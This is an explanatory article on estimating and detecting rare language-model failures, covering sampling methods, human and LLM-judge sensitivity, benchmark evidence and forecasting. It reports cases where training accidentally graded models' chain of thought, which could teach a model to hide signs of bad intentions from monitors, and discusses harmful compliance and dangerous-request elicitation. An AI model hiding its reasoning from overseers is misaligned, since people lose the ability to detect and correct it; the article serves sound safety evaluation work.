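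Other savings were much smaller. On the same problem with votes of four, Gemini's saving was only 1.06-fold. With each model's largest vote size and 10% plain random drawing, the median saving over the 17 combinations was 4.6-fold and the second largest was 17-fold. The popcorn problem, where Gemini's failures were most evenly spread, showed no saving. Kim and colleagues warn that their method may also work less well without voting, which is how most people use a model.

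These comparisons concern precise measurement of a known failure's rate. Most of the estimates have a standard error of about 1% of that rate. A plain random sample would have to contain about 10,000 failures to match that precision. An engineer who only wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure needs a sample that contains three on average. A method that reduces the sample needed for measurement doesn't do the same for discovery, because it can't reduce the sample until the failure has been found.

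A precise rate can still be useful. In votes of 16 on the dolphin template, gpt-oss-20b-low failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%. Qwen failed more than twice as often, but the two models would look identical on an ordinary test of a few hundred questions because both are more than 99.9% accurate.

The team found no failures for nine combinations. It gives such cases an upper bound of 0.00053%, which is what a million independent draws would support at its chosen confidence level. But the draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 prompts, so the bound applies only to those answers, and new answers to the same prompts could fail more often.

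The method also requires the engineer to describe the prompts as a set of blanks, generate new ones on demand and grade the answers automatically. This is possible for school arithmetic, but ordinary chat traffic has no list of blanks and no formula for the right answer. An engineer looking for a serving bug could describe requests by language, length and type of hardware, then send test requests with chosen combinations. A program could check the outputs for an unexpected change of script, but a subtler fault would need human readers, or an LLM judge as a first filter. A person reading one output a minute would need 83 hours to get through even the smallest trial phase, which has 5,000 prompts.

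### Starting before the first failure

A person reading a random sample can notice a failure without knowing in advance what it looks like. Someone who expects badly written code will still notice a sentence in Korean. The methods below can reduce the effort of finding rare failures, including some that random sampling would hardly ever reach, but they require knowing more about the target in advance.

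*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from physical simulation to work on partly written answers. The model begins, say, 100 answers to a single prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. After some tokens, the software pauses and groups the answers by how likely they seem to end in the failure. Suppose four seem more likely to fail than the other 96. The software makes 50 copies from those four and keeps 50 of the others. The 50 copies share the four answers' total weight of 0.04, so each now has a weight of 0.0008. The model continues all 100 answers, and the software sorts them again at the next pause.

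If five of the promising copies end in failure and the weights don't change again, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it noisier. Copies with the same opening are also correlated, like repeated outputs to a trigger prompt, so 50 of them give less information than 50 separate answers.

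This method can direct effort towards a failure before any complete answer has failed. But it requires the engineer to choose the prompt, supply a program that scores finished answers for the failure, and have some signal of whether an unfinished answer is likely to fail. Liu and colleagues take that signal from the model's internal activity, which most outside users can't see. If the definition of the failure changes later, the engineer can rescore the same answers and still get an unbiased estimate, but this doesn't always work if the sampling targeted the old definition.

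Multilevel splitting also uses near misses, but it breaks one very rare event into several steps. If a tenth of cases pass the first level, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for five levels, the final event happens once in 100,000 cases. Each step is common enough to measure with a modest sample. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used this method to estimate how often very small models would choose a particular token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, earlier importance-sampling methods that searched through prompts often found none that produced the token and estimated its probability as zero, which an engineer could easily mistake for safety. Parulekar and Liu searched through the model's internal states instead. Their method works only if the target token is known in advance,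 and it gives a probability without a prompt or output to read.

A second model can help if it shows the same failure more often. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* estimates how often the model Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests, using a version of it that complies far more readily. The method shifts in stages from one model's token probabilities towards the other's, measures compliance where it is common, and extrapolates back to the original model. It needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than plain sampling, but the trend may not hold in other settings. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly uses two checkpoints and requires grading only for the final batch of outputs. It also found that amplification doesn't always reproduce failures that take several forms, which is a weakness when the bug's effects are still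 unknown.

OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. A logistic classifier is a simple statistical model that can use a text's embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, to estimate how likely the text is to belong to some category. Any conversation can be embedded, so the engineer wouldn't need a template with blanks. But a classifier has to learn from labelled examples, and a reasoning model can label them only if its instructions describe what to look for. If the first examples contain no case of the bug, or the instructions don't describe it, LASER would probably have as little to learn from as the cross-entropy method does before its first failure.

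## Readers who overlook what they are shown: evidence from visual search

The sample sizes given so far are large enough only if the reader notices every affected output in the sample. Reader sensitivity, s, is the chance that a reader recognises an affected output when they see one. Most of the evidence about s comes from experiments in which people search pictures for a target, and it suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

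### Rare targets in pictures

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked at displays somewhat like the X-ray images that baggage screeners see, and reported whether each one contained a target. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. So s, the share of targets they noticed, fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

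Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and his co-authors proposed that people who repeatedly answer "no target" correctly start to spend less time on each search. This saves time on empty displays, but they also stop too early on some of the few that contain a target.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists replications of the effect with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. In one mammography experiment, participants missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting but 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common.

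Rates far below 1% are hard to study in a laboratory, because each volunteer would have to view thousands of displays to meet a few targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, gives the main figures. The data covered about 200 million trials and 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the targets from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

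Detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered players' detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between items. Some of this effect may reflect practice, since players had seen the rare items less often, but someone looking for an unfamiliar bug has also had little practice.

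In the game, the rarity of the particular item mattered. Players encountered contraband of some kind much more often than 0.15% of the time and still overlooked most of the rarest kinds. A reader of model outputs may likewise find plenty of ordinary faults, such as clumsy phrasing or a wrong date, but overlook a rare fault of a different kind.

### People reading text

These are all image searches, and most of them take seconds. Reading an answer takes longer and requires understanding it. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often people overlook a rare bug in model transcripts, so the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of reading.

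The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care doctors each handled 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained an error, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, depending on the error, failed to deal with it properly. That corresponds to an s of 0.25 to 0.35, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

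These figures may understate what the doctors noticed, because a doctor could see a flaw and decide it wasn't worth fixing. The doctors were also trying to answer patients, whereas an engineer reading a sample is only looking for faults.

People do much better when they know exactly what they are looking for. Researchers who review medical literature read hundreds or thousands of abstracts and pick out the relevant ones. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which a single reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies, so s was about 0.87. People probably also miss more in text when the targets are rare. In a simulated office job with 300 emails per person, malicious messages succeeded more often when they made up 1% of the mail than when they made up 5% or 20%.

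A reasonable guess for s therefore depends on the bug. Almost anyone would notice a sentence of Korean in an English answer, as in the Codex case, but most readers might miss a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph.

### The cost in extra reading

A sampled output now leads to a detection only if it is affected, which has probability p, and the reader recognises it, which has probability s. The chance of both is p × s, and this takes the place of p in the formula:

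detection probability = 1 − (1 − p × s)^n

For a 95% chance of detection, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p × s), or about 3/(p × s). The table applies this formula to some of the measurements above.

| Reader sensitivity (s) | Source of the figure | Outputs to read if p = 1% | Outputs to read if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reader who misses nothing | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.87 | One person screening abstracts | 343 | 3,442 |
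| 0.7 | Image search with targets in 1% of displays | 427 | 4,279 |
| 0.27 | Airport Scanner items seen under 0.15% of the time | 1,109 | 11,094 |

If readers of text behave like people searching images, s is about 0.7 for a bug in 1% of outputs. The engineer then needs to read 427 outputs instead of 299, which adds about two hours at one output a minute. For a bug in 0.1% of outputs, s could be as low as 0.27. At that sensitivity, the sample grows from 2,995 outputs to about 11,100, and the reading time from 50 hours to 185. The bug is ten times rarer but takes 26 times as much reading to find, because the reader also misses a larger share of the failures.

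An engineer who ignores this and reads only the unadjusted number of outputs has a lower chance of detecting the bug than the 95% the formula gives. With s at 0.7, reading 299 outputs gives an 88% chance of detecting the 1% bug. With s at 0.27, reading 2,995 outputs gives a 55% chance of detecting the 0.1% bug.

The rule of three changes in the same way, to 3/(n × s). If a reader with an s of 0.27 reads 2,995 outputs and reports no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.37%, compared with 0.1% under the original rule.

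The new formula treats each miss as independent, so a reader who misses one affected output may well catch the next. *Errors in visual search* suggests that this assumption is nearly right for targets that are easy to see. When targets were faint, people missed more of them consistently. The equivalent in text might be a false statement that the reader believes. A reader who accepts it in the first affected output will probably accept it in the tenth, and a larger sample won't help.

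### Getting readers to miss less

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people who miss rare targets often do see them, but have already pressed the "no target" key out of habit. Twenty young adults searched groups of everyday objects for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw. Half could press another key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, people without this key missed 31% of the tools, and people with it missed 10%. The second group had missed 27% before making corrections, so most of the improvement came from people catching their own mistakes.

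Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. The evidence for this is weak because each group had only ten people. The group with the correction key missed 10% of tools when they were rare, compared with 4% when half the displays contained one, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The volunteers in the image searches spent under three seconds on each display, on average. Someone who spends a minute on an output is less likely to give the wrong verdict by reflex, so the 30% miss rate from those searches may overstate how much careful readers miss. But doctors reading mammograms and patient messages were not rushing, and they also missed a lot. Letting readers go back and change earlier verdicts takes almost no effort and is worth doing in any case.

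Another explanation is that people's attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and measured how often their minds wandered. If mind wandering also makes readers miss rare failures, several short sessions should work better than one long one.

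Many other remedies have had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which the effect persisted despite a forced delay before answering, video recording of the searchers, and live feedback on which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. The evidence on using two searchers is mixed for images but looks better for text. In the abstract-screening trial, two people working independently missed only 3% of the relevant studies.

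A second reader makes sense when every item matters, as in a medical review, but reading new outputs is a more efficient way to find out whether a bug exists. Suppose the failure rate p is 1% and each reader's sensitivity s is 0.7. Two readers of the same output both miss a failure with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so their combined sensitivity is 0.91. They need 328 outputs for a 95% chance of detection, or 656 readings in total. If they read different outputs, they need only 427 readings. A second reading still helps if the first reader lacks relevant knowledge, such as Korean.

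Changing what readers are asked may help more than adding readers. In Taylor and colleagues' *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, volunteers picked the object that looked most like a target in every display, even those without a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. Three experiments with about 40 people each found no low-prevalence effect under these instructions.

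Becker and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide whether each pick is a real target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision as a second step, the effect came back. This would be a serious problem in an airport queue, but an engineer could work around it more easily. One reader could choose the strangest output in each batch of 20, and a colleague could then examine the choices. If the first reader always chose the failure when a batch contained one, failures would be almost 20 times as common in the colleague's pile as in the original sample. Nobody seems to have tested this with model outputs.

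The best-supported remedy is to make targets less rare by planting some. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve detection, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues scattered 50 displays with known targets among 250 ordinary ones, a tenth of which contained a target. After each planted display, a red circle showed the volunteer where the target was. The volunteers then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

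However, planted targets mainly help people find other targets of the same kind. In another of Becker's experiments, people looked for either a T or an O, and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. When all the planted targets were one letter, people became no better at finding the other. Planting stray Korean sentences in model outputs would probably make readers better at noticing stray languages but do little to help them notice invented facts.

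Feedback may also keep a reader's standards steady. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the low-prevalence effect with an opposite one, in which people count more things as targets as real ones become scarce. After an hour of reading only good answers, a reader might start flagging slightly awkward ones.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted failures

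Planted targets also show how many targets people miss, because whoever planted them knows how many there were. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that airports use to add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real luggage and record whether the screener responds. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

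A team can do the same with model outputs. Suppose it mixes 40 outputs with known failures into 400 real ones without telling the reader which are which. The reader flags 28 of the 40 planted failures and none of the real outputs, so the estimate of s is 28/40, or 0.7. The upper bound on the real affected fraction is then 3/(400 × 0.7), or about 1.1%, compared with 0.75% for a perfect reader.

Forty planted failures give only a rough estimate of s. Clopper and Pearson's method gives a range of about 0.53 to 0.83. A cautious team would use the lower figure, which raises the bound to 1.4%.

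An average can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. Suppose half of the planted outputs contained a stray sentence in another language and half contained an invented figure, and the reader caught 19 of the 20 stray sentences and 9 of the 20 invented figures. The total is still 28, but s is 0.95 for stray sentences and 0.45 for invented figures, and the bounds are about 0.8% and 1.7%. The exercise gives no estimate for a kind of failure that nobody planted.

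The planted outputs have to look like real ones. If an engineer damages good answers by hand, the errors may be too obvious, which would make s look higher than it is. Outputs saved from earlier incidents are better, as are outputs from a deliberately broken copy of the model or its serving software.

Planting failures also changes the reader's behaviour. In this example one output in eleven is a planted failure, so the reader sees failures often and probably stays more alert than usual. The measured s applies to sessions run the same way, and would be too optimistic for a session with nothing planted. A team that relies on s should keep planting failures in every session.

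### A language model as the first reader

A team can have an LLM judge read all the outputs and pass the suspicious ones to a person, instead of drawing outputs at random. Suppose the bug affects 100 of 100,000 outputs, or 0.1%. The judge flags 90% of the affected outputs and, by mistake, 1% of the clean ones.

| | Affected | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
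| Flagged by the judge | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

About 8% of the outputs flagged by the judge are real failures, compared with 0.1% of all outputs, an enrichment of 83. A person who recognises every failure would need to read 35 randomly chosen flagged outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Without the judge, they would need to read 2,995 outputs.

The person reading the flagged outputs will probably also recognise failures better, because failures are less rare among them. Without corrections, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 19% of the tools when 10% of displays contained one. If the reader misses the same share of failures, the required sample rises from 35 to 44 outputs.

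The judge's false flags matter more than its misses here. If it caught 45 real failures instead of 90, the person would need to read 68 flagged outputs. If it caught 90 but wrongly flagged 10% of the clean outputs, the person would need to read 335. For a rare bug, the enrichment is roughly the judge's sensitivity divided by its false-flag rate, and the false-flag rate can easily vary by a factor of ten or more.

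All of this depends on the judge recognising the bug. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes written from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, with the two notes in each pair identical except for one planted error. In some pairs the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in others it added or altered something. Eight judge designs read the transcript and the notes and looked for problems. They scored the flawed note below the other version in 79% to 94% of pairs when content was added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when a fact was left out, where guessing would give 50%.

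In practice a judge sees one note at a time, without an error-free version to compare it with. Under those conditions, none of the eight designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. If a judge flags 5% of the affected outputs and 5% of the clean ones, it provides no enrichment. Failures are as rare among the flagged outputs as among all outputs, so the person must still read 2,995.

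Giving the judge something definite to check helped, whereas different wording and repeated votes didn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A version that worked in several steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single-prompt version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If omissions occurred in 0.1% of notes, a person would need to read about 330 flagged notes from the first version, or about 505 from the second. Both numbers are far below 2,995. The first version requires less reading, even though it catches fewer omissions, because it raises fewer false flags.

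An engineer who doesn't yet know what the bug looks like can't write such a checklist. A judge told to look for rude or factually wrong answers may pass a polite, correct answer that is partly in Korean. A general question, such as whether anything is wrong with the output, may catch gibberish but is a poor way to find omissions. The difference between catching errors and catching omissions may be smaller for people. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors who checked patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught few of either.

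A judge that misses many failures can also make a clean result look stronger than it is. If a person reads 35 flagged outputs and finds no failure, the team may conclude that the bug affects less than 0.1% of outputs. That is correct if the judge catches 90% of cases, but if it catches only 9%, the same result is compatible with a bug in 1% of all outputs. The team can test the judge with planted failures, just as it tests people, and should still have someone read a random sample of the outputs the judge did not flag.

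### Bugs with no visible symptom

Some bugs leave every output looking normal. Reader sensitivity and detection probability are then both zero, however many outputs anyone reads, so the engineer has to inspect something else, such as the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They try not to reward or punish what it contains, since that could teach the model to hide those signs.

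According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the reward process in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that someone who read 100 random examples of the reward process's input, and knew to look for this error, would probably have caught it. At a rate of 8%, a sample of that size has a 99.98% chance of including a case. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so 100 examples would have had less than a 1% chance of including it.

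OpenAI disclosed a similar fault in 2026. In some training runs, the models that graded answers were accidentally given the reasoning too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI put the affected share at 1.5% of the recorded training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the fault by building an automatic detector for such grading and scanning past training runs with it.

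## What finding nothing proves: safety benchmarks with no recorded failure

A careful reader may check a large random sample of a model's outputs, find no failures and still not know how far to trust the model. The same is true for developers when a model gets a perfect score on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kaur calculated how much evidence of safety a perfect score provides on eight widely used benchmarks, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each.

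A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench's 520 prompts and a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT's 313. Even on the largest of the eight suites, the chance is 12%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. If the harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to do the same, and seven of the suites have more than that.

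These percentages come from the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so they would be the same for any model. Not all the suites measure harm. XSTest, the smallest, uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice exam. Many benchmark prompts are also variations on a few templates, so failures cluster and a clean result is more likely than the percentages suggest.

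OpenAI has published a real example of an uninformative perfect score. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's test results for four successive models with their behaviour in ChatGPT. The test for extremist content, which used prompts taken from past misbehaviour, recorded no failures for any of the four. In ChatGPT, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. Even at the highest rate, a random sample would need about 65,000 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

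### How far a clean sample should change an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely either way, so it favours neither. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose a model's harm rate is either p_high or some lower figure, p_low. A sample of n independent outputs is clean with probability (1 − p_high)^n in one case and (1 − p_low)^n in the other. Dividing gives

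likelihood ratio of a clean sample = [(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n

In Kaur's example, a developer hopes that a new model has halved the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, and tests it on 520 prompts. The test will record no failures 59.4% of the time if the rate is still 0.1%, and 77.1% of the time if it is 0.05%. A result with no failures is therefore 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one (0.594/0.771).

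The developer multiplies this ratio by the odds they would have given the higher rate before the test. If they thought the two rates equally likely, those odds were 1 to 1. After a perfect score on 520 prompts, the odds are 0.77 to 1, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 44%.

For small failure rates, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio after n clean outputs is about −n × (p_high − p_low), so rarer harms need proportionally more prompts. It takes 138 clean outputs to halve the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 1,386 to halve the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05%.

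The ratio needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. A developer who starts from even odds therefore needs a ratio of 0.01. If the acceptable failure rate is half the feared rate, Kaur's formula requires 915 clean outputs for a feared rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

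### When one failure counts for more

Now suppose the 520 prompts produce exactly one harmful answer. The probability of one failure in n outputs is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). The n in front cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

likelihood ratio of one failure = (p_high / p_low) × [(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^(n − 1)

When comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 2 × 0.77, or 1.54, whereas no failures would have divided them by only 1.30. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, always with 520 prompts.

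| Rates compared | Effect of a clean sample on the odds of the higher rate | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | Divides them by 13.7 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | Divides them by 3.7 | Divides them by 1.8 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | Divides them by 1.30 | Multiplies them by 1.54 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | Divides them by 1.03 | Multiplies them by 1.95 |

In the top row, finding only one harmful answer in 520 outputs is evidence that the model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. A sample of that size should contain about five failures if the rate is 1% and two or three if it is 0.5%. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, but it is closer to the prediction for 0.5%. Finding no failures would be stronger evidence for the lower rate, because zero is even further below what a 1% rate predicts.

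In the bottom row, a clean sample is likely at either rate, so it does little to show which rate is correct. A failure is unlikely at both rates, but about twice as likely at the higher one.

A clean sample and a single failure carry equal weight when the clean sample divides the odds by as much as the failure multiplies them. If R is the ratio for a clean sample, this means 2R = 1/R, so R is 0.707. With 520 prompts, that happens when the higher rate is 0.133%. In general, if the lower rate is half the higher one, the two results carry equal weight when the higher rate is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. So in a larger test, a clean result outweighs a single failure at rarer rates too.

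### The probability that a bug remains

An engineer looking for a bug usually compares a bug with no bug, rather than one failure rate with another. If there is no bug, every sample is clean, so the likelihood ratio of a clean sample is simply (1 − p)^n. Write b for the probability of a bug before any reading. Then

probability of a bug after n clean outputs = b × (1 − p)^n / [b × (1 − p)^n + 1 − b]

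Suppose a team has just changed its serving software, and one in five such changes has broken something in the past, so the engineer starts at b = 20%. The table shows, for two possible bugs, the probability that the bug is present after the engineer has read different numbers of outputs without finding a failure.

| Clean outputs read | If the bug would affect 1% of outputs | If it would affect 0.1% |
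|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 15.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 8.4% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.001% | 1.2% |

After 300 clean outputs, an engineer worried about the more common bug can reasonably stop, since the probability that it exists is now about 1%. An engineer worried about the rarer bug has learned very little from five hours of reading, and the probability of that bug is still about 16%. If both report their figure to the same manager as "the probability of a bug", both are right, but the manager needs to ask which bug each of them means.

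Most engineers don't know how common a bug would be. Suppose this engineer splits the initial 20% probability equally between a common bug and a rare one. After 300 clean outputs, the total probability of a bug is 9%, and if there is one, there is a 94% chance that it's the rare kind. The probability of a common bug has fallen from 10% to less than 1%, while the probability of a rare one has fallen only from 10% to about 8%.

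The result also depends on the starting probability. If user complaints had already made a bug 80% likely, 300 clean outputs would lower that probability to 16% for a bug in 1% of outputs and to 75% for one in 0.1%. Clean outputs are also weaker evidence if the reader misses some failures. For a reader who catches 70% of them, the 1.2% in the table becomes 2.9%.

A better test can provide stronger evidence than a longer one. In Kaur's example, an expert campaign to make a model misbehave would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If ordinary prompts caused misbehavior 0.1% of the time in an unsafe model and 0.05% in a safe one, it would take about 4,400 of them without a failure to reach the same ratio. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many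 prompts the expert tries, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Someone also has to measure both success rates, ideally starting with a model known to be unsafe, because a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones has a ratio of only 0.67 when it fails.

### Why no clean sample excludes every bug

However many outputs the engineer reads, a sufficiently rare bug will probably not appear in them. A bug that affects less than about 0.05/n of all outputs will be absent from at least 95% of samples of n outputs. For a sample of 300, that limit is one output in 6,000. At that rate, a service that gives a billion responses a day would produce about 170,000 affected ones daily. For a sample of a million, the limit is one in 20 million, or 50 affected responses a day.

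People who certify aircraft software have long faced this difficulty. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability that the software has no fault at all, based on how carefully its makers designed and checked it. The chance of n uses without a failure is then

P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − p)^n

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, so strong evidence of good design can support a claim about a very long period. The second term uses the value of p that gives the most pessimistic prediction. A high p would probably have caused a failure during testing, and a very low p will probably never cause one, so the worst value lies in between.

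The engineer starts with an 80% chance of no bug, reads 300 clean outputs and wants to predict the next 100,000. In the worst case, p is about 0.006% and the chance that all 100,000 will be clean is 80.3%, barely above the initial 80%. If the engineer had read 30,000 clean outputs instead of 300, the worst-case chance would be 89%.

A new type of aircraft might make 1,000 test flights and then 100 million or more in service. Rushby and his co-authors suggest predicting only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then using those flights as evidence for the next six. Releasing a model gradually could work the same way, as long as somebody would notice any failures.

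If the tests might all be repeating each other, a long run of successes makes that suspicion more plausible. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more successes can then eventually reduce confidence in a low failure rate, but only if the assessor has ruled out the possibility that the software has no faults.

Even a very low bound on how often a failure occurs does not limit the damage it can do. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that if a failure can do unlimited harm, no sampling method can bound the expected harm, because the failure might be too rare to appear in a sample.

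Their own method bounds the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen. The tester can check the bound after every output and stop as soon as it is low enough. In simulations based on about 5,000 real coding sessions, with 538 kinds of failure, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. This is a weak assurance for so much reading, though a developer who can fix each kind of failure as it appears may find it more useful than a bound on all failures.

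Before searching, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI predicted that the new model would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of 0.003% or more. An automated search of about 700,000 items found none. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%. Their limit is higher because they assumed that the search would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. At a rate of 0.003%, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

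### Forecasting from near misses

A clean output can come from a prompt that almost never causes a failure or from one that often does. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested prompts three times on each of several models and recorded no failure for 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. But three clean outputs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% for that pair.

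Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to predict failures that a small test is likely to miss. They estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output to that prompt shows the behaviour. They then measure how quickly this probability rises among the ten most failure-prone prompts, and assume it keeps rising in the same way.

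Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth most failure-prone has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the most failure-prone has one of 10^−4. Then about one prompt in 100 reaches 10^−6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the prompt is ten times rarer. If this continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000. Those prompts would cause the failure 0.2% and 1.7% of the time, although the original test would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

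The actual method converts each elicitation probability into a score, −ln(−ln(probability)), plots it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and fits a straight line through all ten points. Extreme value theory justifies this by showing that, for a wide range of distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of a few standard shapes. The line gives a probability for each future prompt, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − probability) terms. This is the basic detection formula with a different p for each prompt.

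Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% underestimated the probability. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a sample with no failures would not have given any forecast by itself.

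Measuring the elicitation probabilities can take a lot of compute. For most of the experiments, the team calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. If many different answers would count as harmful, someone has to generate outputs and count the harmful ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of outputs needed by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweighting the results.

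For the forecast to hold, future prompts must also resemble the test prompts, and the line must stay straight well beyond the last measured point. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts can be badly wrong when these conditions don't hold. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to about 2,000 was too low by a factor of around 60.

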